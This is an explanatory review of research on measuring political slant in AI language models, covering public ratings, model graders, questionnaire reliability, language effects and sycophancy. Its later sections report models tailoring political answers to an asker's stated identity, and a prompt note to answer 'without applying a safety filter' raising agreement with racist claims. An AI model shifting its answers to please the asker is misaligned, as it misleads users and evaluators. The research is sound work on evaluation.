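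When raters use a scale with several steps, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "far left" and "neutral" more than one between "slightly left" and "neutral". A high kappa shows only that the raters apply the definitions in the same way. Raters who are all liberal graduate students may agree perfectly and still miss a slant that conservatives would notice.

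### What Democrats and Republicans see

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided that problem by asking the public. They put 30 political questions, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). They then showed 10,007 Americans the answers side by side, without the models' names, and collected 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Comparing two answers is easier than placing one on a scale, because people can agree that one answer is further left without agreeing on where the centre is.

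On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

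One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "shows that human life is always valuable" and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. People rated that answer as left-leaning. A Google model wrote a neutral answer, with strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remain divided.

The Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of the study, because many Democrats evidently recognised their own side's arguments in the answers. If the result came only from Republicans' distrust of technology companies, Democrats should have seen no slant, or a slant to the right. Those who recognised their side's arguments did not necessarily think the answers were wrong.

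Hall describes a later run, with the major models available by late summer 2025, in *AI’s Political Architecture*. Raters saw every major model except Gemini as left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which the essay gives ratings by party. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. In the earlier study, instructing models to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw.

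The method cannot distinguish a slanted answer from one that states unwelcome facts. The researchers limited this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, and Hall agrees that facts should sometimes outweigh perceptions. Companies also release new models every few months, and surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat regularly.

### Models as graders

A language model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal prompt through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal prompt contains a complaint about "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

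The model under test answers each prompt, and GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies, grades the answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the political stance of the prompt;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side of a question on which there are several legitimate views;
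- refusing to engage without a good reason.

The grader then gives an overall score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate what it considers objective, and used them to refine the grader's instructions. Even these answers score above zero because the rubric is so strict.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. That is a drop of 0.03 to 0.04 on the full scale, and the scores alone don't show whether users would notice it. When the models were biased, they mostly stated personal opinions, covered only one side or amplified the user's stance. In all the model families, charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative prompts did.

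Only that last finding has a political direction. An answer can lose points for favouring either side, so a model's average may be lower because it gives fewer opinions, not because it has moved right or towards the centre.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could show bias under this estimate.

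*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a model's answers to opposing requests, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that cover 150 topics and nine types of task. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and its partner for an essay in favour of a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures. Even-handedness measures whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Opposing perspectives measures how often an answer acknowledges the other side, and the refusal score measures how often the model declines. Two entirely one-sided essays can therefore get full marks for even-handedness and none for opposing perspectives.

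Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed. Anthropic says that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference, so the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may not come from the models themselves.

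### Can a model judge another model's politics?

Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. A judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect, and the public has little reason to trust companies that evaluate their own models.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly higher scores to Gemini and Grok than to itself, which is evidence against the simplest form of this worry, that a grader favours its maker's products. Anthropic also had other models grade some of the answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94%, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

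These rates are not corrected for chance agreement, and the correction could be large because most models pass most pairs. If each grader passed 90% of the pairs, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. An agreement rate of 92% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.56, and 85% to about 0.17. On that assumption, the models are still clearly more consistent than people, but they agree much less about which pairs are unequal than the 92% figure suggests.

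The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* shows where GPT-5 and Claude differed as graders on a sample of 250 prompts. They differed most on Llama 4's even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely said that the issue was complex, or when both were helpful but one was better argued, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama 4's even-handedness score of 66% is therefore partly due to Claude's stricter reading of the instructions.

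Adding a second grading model from another company can't rule out a bias that both models share. GPT-5 and Claude learned from similar kinds of text, and models from both companies usually score left of center on questionnaires. If both slightly overrate left-wing arguments, they will agree with each other and make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and Farhin (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found no statistically significant link between models' positions on political tests and their errors when classifying political bias in text. This is mildly reassuring, although their test could have been too weak to detect a link.

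Hall's comparison with the public is more worrying for grader-based tests. He reports that models' ratings of slant frequently diverge from those of ordinary Americans. A grader should be fairly reliable at detecting that one essay has five arguments and its partner has two, and anyone can check this by reading them. Its rating of whether an essay sounds left-wing is weaker evidence of how readers will judge the essay.

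### Two outside tests from 2026

In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test that neither company controlled. Kevin Schaul, who reported the story, used political questions "designed by researchers", according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The test recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

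The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving both sides in 93% of its answers. Each model answered 30 questions, so one answer changes a model's percentage by more than three points.

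The prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
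| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The bottom row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter removed a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. "No" had counted as the left-leaning answer, although many Republicans would agree with it.

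The replication shows that the Post's figures don't describe ordinary use. A thirty-word answer has room for about one argument, so the Post's test is close to a forced choice and mainly shows which argument a model puts first. But the lean did not disappear in longer answers. Other models judged the overall tendency of each answer in the bottom row and rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% solidly left. They rated 15.8% of Claude's answers centre-left and found that 81.1% took no side.

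The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so the objection to using models as graders applies here too. However, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's own 180 labels. The judges also found much more slant in an OpenAI model than in Claude, which a simple bias toward OpenAI would not produce.

Bruinsma's team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested longer writing before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 proposals from voting-advice questionnaires, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a press release or a social media post. Each prompt came in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions. Six models produced 148,302 responses, about 1% of which were blank. Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the five labels, which the researchers converted to scores from +2 ("only pro") to −2 ("only con").

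On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con. Leaving out three refusals, its score is

(2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83 on a third gender. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok took the conservative side both times, while the other five, on average, wrote in favour of both a third gender and the repeal.

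That combination would be odd for anyone with a political position, but the wording of the prompts may explain it. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a favourable answer. Under neutral wording, none of the models wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The scores are therefore a poor measure of a model's political position, but they are useful for comparing the six models because all of them received the same prompts.

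In that comparison, Grok differed from the other models most clearly on migration, crime and gender. Its answers were much more favourable to making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03 for the others), deporting foreigners immediately for minor offences (+1.43 against +0.63) and sending children to prison (+1.40 against +0.63). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links these differences to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026).

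Grok's apparent leaning depends heavily on the test. The American public saw it as one of the most left-leaning models in 2025. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's test of four chatbots, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of the other three favoured the left. Changes between versions may explain some of this difference, but the Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3. The Post found that it gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones, though its answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning. The two tests' results are compatible if Grok 4.3 is conservative on a few topics and otherwise resembles its competitors.

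The Swedish researchers also measured how far each model was from each party. All six were closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. No difference between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure also favours moderate parties. The questionnaires give each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal, never 0, so a model that wrote only balanced text would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whether left or right.

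This matters most for OpenAI's model, which wrote mainly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model. In the Post's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided. The two tests used different versions, languages and topics, but they also gave the models different amounts of space, and the replication showed how much space alone can change the results. The Swedish labels also still need a human check. Two people were due to code a sample of 540 responses but had not finished when the paper appeared.

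### Why an even-handed model can still lean

Four of the six models in Anthropic's test scored 94% or more for even-handedness, but every model that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with American voters fell on the Democratic side. Both results can be correct because the tests leave different parts of the response open.

In a paired test, each request specifies which side to argue. The model has to write a good case for school vouchers and a good case against them, regardless of which policy it would pick if asked. Current models are good at following such directions. In the Swedish study, between 83% and 93% of texts supported the proposal when the prompt called it a good idea, and at least 97% opposed it when the prompt called it a bad one.

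A forced-choice item doesn't tell the model which side to take, so a slight tendency towards the left-wing option can lead it to choose that option every time. The same tendency might make its left-wing essays only a little better than its right-wing ones, and a grader could easily rate every pair as even-handed.

Training for neutrality can widen the gap between the two results. Anthropic rewards Claude for discussing politics without taking sides, and for answers that would not identify it as liberal or conservative. A model trained this way can learn to present several views whenever it has room, but still pick the same option as before when only one is allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved roughly like this when tested on the Post's questions. On contested questions with no word limit, it always covered both sides, but 29.5% of its answers still showed some preference for the left-leaning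 arguments. With a 30-word limit, it gave only the left-leaning case in 43% of its answers.

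## Whether the result survives a change of wording, format or language

A political test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated with changes that shouldn't matter, and valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. A reliable test can still be invalid if it consistently measures something other than politics.

A test can be perfectly reliable and still not measure a model's politics. On the Political Compass Test the first option is "Strongly disagree", so a model that always picks the first option would strongly disagree with all 62 statements. Debevc and colleagues calculate that it would score 0 on the economic axis but land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. The scores differ because agreement points in the same political direction on 31 of the 43 social statements, while the economic statements split nine and nine. The model would get the same scores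 on every run, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

### Order and wording

Real models have weaker versions of this habit, favouring certain positions in a list or certain labels, such as "A". Debevc and colleagues cancelled both preferences by using four arrangements: the original, one with the answers reversed, one with the labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that only follows positions or labels then scores at the centre on average. The method cannot cancel a tendency to agree, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list.

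Small changes in the question can also shift a model's score. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, kept the test's statements fixed and changed only the words that introduced them. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its (economic, social) score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Mistral 7B also moved by about three points between two introductions. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten introductions.

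Sakhawat and colleagues later tried ten introductions from that paper on seven newer models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. On the economic axis of the Compass, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variance in scores and differences between introductions for 0.5%.

These percentages compare the effect of wording with the distance between models, so they would look small if the models were far apart. If the models' average scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is probably an overestimate for models that mostly fall in one quarter of the chart, the 0.5% would correspond to shifts of about 0.2 points. The 0.5% includes only shifts that all the models share. An introduction that pushes one model left and another right adds instead to the unexplained 2.6%, which would correspond to about 0.5 points. Even so, the newer models seem much steadier than GPT-3.5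 and Mistral 7B were.

### Forced answers, free answers and refusals

Röttger and colleagues also raise the main objection to forced choice, which is that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is poor evidence about the model. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, and ten of them used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options.

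When they then removed the pressure, four of their ten models, including three versions of GPT, gave no usable answer to any of the 62 statements. Even the most compliant model failed on about a quarter of them. The researchers read a sample of 100 of these failures and found that 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 declined to answer. If a questionnaire has no neutral option, researchers have to discard balanced answers or pressure the model until it gives a different one.

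The kind of pressure also mattered. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made the Llama 2 models stop complying, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any version. The choice of prompt can therefore determine which models researchers can score.

Röttger's team also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free-text responses to each statement, such as blog posts and opinion pieces. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the reverse pattern. The paper describes the free-text answers as more right-leaning and more libertarian. The rightward shift rests on very few statements, since the reported percentages imply that 4 of 6 economic reversals moved right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. The libertarian shift could come from a greater readiness to disagree, because disagreeing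 with most of the social statements counts as libertarian. The free-text prompts also demanded a "clear stance", so they still differed considerably from ordinary use.

A model's justifications may be more stable than its stances. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found that similar justifications recurred across models and prompts even when the stances differed.

Refusals are a smaller problem in recent models, but how often they occur varies by model and language. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable answer almost 60 times as often in Russian as in English, while the Qwen 3 models nearly always answered in every language. If a model skips the questions on which it would have sounded most conservative, its remaining answers will make it look further left than it is, and a comparison between languages will partly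 reflect which questions it skipped.

### Three hundred versions of one test

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues reported a study that varied most of these factors at once. They gave the Political Compass test to four Gemma 3 models from Google and four Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, in 14 languages. For each model they sampled 300 configurations, each combining a language, an introductory note, instructions, answer labels and an order of presentation. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, and repeated the procedure at three levels of numerical precision. In a separate experiment in English, the models wrote an answer first and then chose the option that matched it.

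| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Language | Often 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Options before the question instead of after it | Less than language |
| Numerical precision | The smallest effect |
| A note saying that this is a political test | Usually a slight move towards the centre |
| Written answer first | 0.65 points left, 0.72 libertarian; neither clearly different from zero |
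| Written answer first, with reasoning switched on (Qwen only) | 1.91 points left, 1.54 libertarian |
| A note to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" (written answers) | 0.59 to 3.12 points authoritarian; up to 0.81 right |

The wording of the instructions and the order of the options also had statistically significant effects on both axes in every model except the smallest. The two comparisons between written and direct answers are the weakest evidence in the table because only 12 configurations per model matched exactly. They suggest that written answers are not necessarily less left-wing than direct ones.

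The safety-filter note raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement that astrology explains many things by 1.20. The models seem to have become more likely to agree with whatever statement they were given, which would move the social score without any change in political outlook.

The larger models still leaned left-libertarian on average. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the economic answers pointed left and 70% of the social answers pointed in the libertarian direction, compared with the 50% expected from a model that ignored the statements. The figures for the largest Qwen model were 67% and 69%. On economics, Gemma took the left-wing side on about 13 of the 18 statements, which is a clear but not uniform lean. When the researchers told the same Gemma model to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly" on 21% of economic statements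 instead of 61%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes, so it sat near the centre of the chart because its answers had no consistent relation to the statements. A reader who saw only the chart might have mistaken it for the most balanced of the eight models.

Researchers often set a model to give its most probable answer every time, so that repeated runs agree. Debevc and colleagues also found that, for the larger models, this left the total uncertainty about the same because the scores became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Repeating one prompt many times is therefore a poor substitute for testing many different prompts.

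### A questionnaire with better credentials

All of these variations kept the Political Compass's statements. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared these statements with political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They object that some of the Compass's statements are loaded or barely political, and that its makers have published little about how they developed and tested them.

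The researchers gave 11 models 89 statements from the two sources. Each statement had three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a reversal that expressed the opposing political view. They ran each version three times with each of ten introductions, which produced 88,110 responses, nearly all free text. A classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the team discarded the third of the data with the lowest classifier confidence.

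Their score starts with the share of a model's answers that agree with left-wing statements, minus the share that disagree. It does the same for right-wing statements, and then takes

(right − left) / 2

A score of −1 is entirely left and +1 entirely right. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, a balance of 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its balance on those is −0.3, and its score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with 80% of the statements on each side has the same balance for both and scores 0. The formula therefore cancels out a general tendency to agree, which reordering the answer options cannot do.

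No model scored clearly on the right, and the instruction-tuned models generally leaned left. But the Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, most clearly GPT-3.5. The two sets of statements put pairs of models in the same order about 86% of the time on economics and 80% on culture. The models were already old when the paper appeared, so its lasting value is its comparison of the two sets of statements.

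The choice of statements can change where a model is placed politically. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Many voters hold both views, but a questionnaire with only one of these statements would have placed the model on the right or on the left.

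### The language of the prompt

The evidence on language is mixed. The effect of about half a point in Debevc's study rarely changed the overall picture, and role instructions such as "libertarian left" moved the models in similar directions in all 14 languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven models in the same 14 languages, found larger exceptions. In Turkish, the smaller Aya-Expanse model from the Canadian company Cohere scored in the authoritarian-right quadrant. The larger version was firmly left-libertarian in most other languages but closer to the centre in Turkish. For the larger model, 44 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the economic axis and 53 on the social axis.

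Differences between languages may be concentrated in particular questions. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, report that every instruction-tuned model with consistent answers gave language-specific answers, but only to certain questions. An average over a whole questionnaire could easily hide these differences.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) reported the same pattern in longer writing. The study covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten under neutral instructions. A simple classifier learned to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages, then placed the neutral ones between them. Each model's own passages therefore set the two ends of the scale in each language.

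About 12% of the variation in these neutral passages was systematically related to the model, language or topic. Language accounted for 62% of that systematic variation, and the model for 12%. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language made the models lean the same way on every topic. The pattern was similar in different companies' models, and the average of any ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61).

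The other 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. It stayed almost the same when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' writing, so it came from differences between the prompts. Those prompts differed in more than phrasing, since one might ask for a news article on the technology of climate policy and another for an editorial on its economics. So the 88% doesn't measure how much paraphrasing alone matters, but it is a good reason not to judge a model by one essay.

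To check the classifier's scores, three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing those scores. The two who read English chose the same point on a five-point scale 62% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. For single passages, the correlation between the classifier's scores and the raters' was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two English readers. For averages over a topic, it was 0.51 to 0.77. The classifier is therefore much better at comparing topics than at judging individual texts, and nobody has checked it against readers in the other 12 languages.

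Translation could explain part of the result, because an AI model translated the prompts into each language only once. Swapping one near-synonym for another within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, while changing the language moved it by 0.28. The results also cannot show whether one language is to the left or right of another, because the study measures closeness to the "for" side of positions that include both "security measures" and "environmental policies".

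### What the social axis measures

A model can get the same score on every version of a test even if the test doesn't measure what it is meant to. The social axis of the Political Compass appears to measure views about state power. To check whether it does, Sakhawat and colleagues also gave 26 models two other political quizzes, including SapplyValues, which scores authority and cultural progressivism separately.

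The three quizzes agreed closely on economics, with correlations above 0.9. But the Compass's social axis correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' authority scale, and at 0.72 with its progressivism scale. So the models that score as most libertarian on the Compass tend to be the most culturally progressive, and not necessarily the most opposed to state power. (The paper also gives the 0.72 figure as 0.64, before aligning the direction of the scales. Reversing a scale should change only the sign, so one of the figures must be wrong, but both are far above 0.03.)

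The correlation may also be near zero because all 26 models gave similar answers about authority, so that their scores differed mostly by chance. The authority scale of SapplyValues could also be the faulty one.

Debevc's study gives some independent support to the cultural reading. The researchers asked models to answer as authoritarian leftists. With the smallest model excluded, 74% of the economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of the social answers moved in the authoritarian direction. In this role, one model rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and the test counted that as a libertarian answer, though a committed communist might well have said the same. So "left-libertarian" is a misleading name for the usual result, and "economically left and culturally progressive" would be more accurate.

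### Whether answers to a questionnaire predict anything else

People's answers to psychological questionnaires predict some of what they do. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for eight open models, using questionnaires about values and personality, not politics. To measure behaviour, they calculated the probability each model assigned to each of five possible replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Ratings by 681 people had already linked the replies to particular values and traits.

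Two questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between a questionnaire and the model's everyday replies was only about 0.3. For personality, the correlation with everyday replies was 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one.

The researchers suggest that the models recognise what a questionnaire measures. An item about having "a forgiving nature" obviously concerns agreeableness, and a model trained to be pleasant will endorse it. When the team rewrote the personality items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait became much less consistent. The purpose of political statements is often just as obvious, so the same could happen with them, though the study did not test this.

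The correlations may also be low because the measure of behaviour is unreliable. The models did not assign similar probabilities to replies linked to the same value. The researchers answer that human ratings of the same replies did show some structure, and that people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with. This makes it unlikely that the replies are meaningless, but a model's probability for a fixed text could still be a noisy guide to what it would write.

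There is less direct evidence for politics, but it points the same way. Sakhawat's data show no clear link between quiz scores and news-labelling errors. In Debevc's study, political roles that moved a model by several points on the Compass had only modest effects on its judgments of hate speech.

### When many imperfect tests agree

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on a variety of tests. If the lean came from defects in the Compass, other tests should not reproduce it.

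Agreement among several tests is evidence of a political lean if the tests have different defects. Suppose a model has no lean, and each of five tests is independently as likely to place it on the left as on the right. The chance that all five place it on the left is 1 in 32. But if a single defect causes all five results, the tests will always agree, and five provide no more evidence than one.

Rozado's tests all used fixed answers, so they share the problems of forced choice and of statements with an obvious purpose. Their agreement is good evidence only that models pick left-wing options on questionnaires. Models also adjust to what the asker seems to believe, so similar-sounding prompts could push the results of several tests in the same direction.

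Other methods avoid these defects. Debevc's team controlled for the order of the options, and Faulborn's team reversed every statement and let the models answer freely. The Americans who rated models' answers in 2025 read ordinary prose on contested questions, and many Democrats among them also saw a left slant. It is hard to think of one defect that would push all of these results to the left. The most plausible candidate is the use of statements that decent or well-informed people of any party would reject, like the one about racial superiority. Such statements could push scores on the Compass to the left, but they can't explain why readers saw a slant in answers about the death penalty.

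The direction of the lean in large tuned models is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on how it is measured. For base models, even the direction can be uncertain. In Faulborn's study, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". Different questionnaires with the same introduction would have agreed with each other about that model, but changing the introduction could have reversed all their results.

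## Who the model takes the questioner to be

People's survey answers depend partly on who is asking. Researchers call these interviewer effects and have studied, for example, how an interviewer's race affects what Black Americans say about race in election surveys. Someone may adjust an answer out of politeness or caution without changing their mind, so survey answers partly reflect the interview situation. A language model filling in a questionnaire has no interviewer, but the wording and format still give clues about who is asking.

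Models tend to fit their answers to what the asker seems to believe or want, which is called sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that preference training may reward sycophancy, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Even a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over an equally good one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.2 points higher. If RLHF reaches its optimum, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

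Real training may not get close to that solution. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies often left it unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation or a combination of the two made models more sycophantic. The mechanism also has no political direction of its own, since it rewards agreement with conservatives and liberals alike.

### The same questions from different askers

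Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether sycophancy affects models' answers to political questionnaires. In April 2026 they gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion polls. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then repeated the Compass, the quiz and the 500 poll questions that divide the parties most, changing only a sentence about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

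With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. For the poll questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to test whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. The middle column of the table gives the range across the six models, and the last column gives an average from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions.

| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer |
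|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

A single sentence about the asker therefore put every model on the Republican side. On the Compass, which the researchers rescored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 moved from −1.26 to +0.73. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint, and the sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50. Presenting the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the poll results by no more than five percentage points, so the models were not reacting to just any introduction.

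A model could read the conservative sentence as a request to answer in the role of a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. But they also tried "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation", which is hard to read as a role for the model, and a matching introduction from a progressive think tank. Both introductions produced the same pattern with smaller shifts, so the asker's apparent politics seem to matter too.

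### Why the shift to the right was larger

In the paper, models shifted their answers about eight times as far for the conservative questioner as for the progressive one. Their answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans' for the conservative and 0.010 closer to Democrats' for the progressive, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance.

But distance from Democrats is a poor measure of leftward movement in a model that already answers like them. In the earlier made-up question about income inequality, half of Democrats chose A, the most left-wing option, and 30% chose B. A model that switches from always choosing B to always choosing A has moved left. Before rescaling, its distance from Democrats stays at 0.75, while its distance from Republicans rises from 1.2 to 2.0.

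The ratio is also unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive introduction changed the distance from Democrats by 0.000. The rightward shift hardly changed, so it is the reliable part of the result.

The shares in the table give a less dramatic picture, because the two shifts were about the same size relative to how far the share could move in each direction. At the midpoint of each range, the progressive introduction raised the Democratic share from about 74% to 89%, or 58% of the way to 100%. The conservative introduction lowered it to about 29%, or 61% of the way to zero.

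Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a ceiling could explain the asymmetry, but they favour the explanation that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants left-leaning answers. A progressive introduction would then add little new information. The table below shows what each explanation predicts. Both predict much the same thing for the two partisan introductions, so the last column matters most.

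| Explanation | Conservative asker | Progressive asker | Asker with no stated politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's positions are fixed | No change | No change | No change |
| The model leans left and adapts equally to both sides, up to a ceiling | Large shift right | Small shift left | Little change |
| The lean comes from assuming a liberal asker | Large shift right | Little change | Clear shift towards the centre |
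| Result | Large shift right | Small to moderate shift left | Very small shift |

The results rule out fixed positions. For the last column, the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a survey from the post. On the 30 most partisan questions, the ordinary American introduction moved answers away from Democrats' answers by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican introduction. Almost all of the 0.035 shift came from GPT-5 and Claude. The retiree introduction had a similar effect, and the student introduction had almost none.

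This is evidence against the idea that most of the lean comes from models treating the asker as liberal. It isn't decisive, because the researchers didn't check which answers the models predicted these three people wanted. A model might predict that an ordinary American with a survey also wants the liberal answer.

### What six models can show

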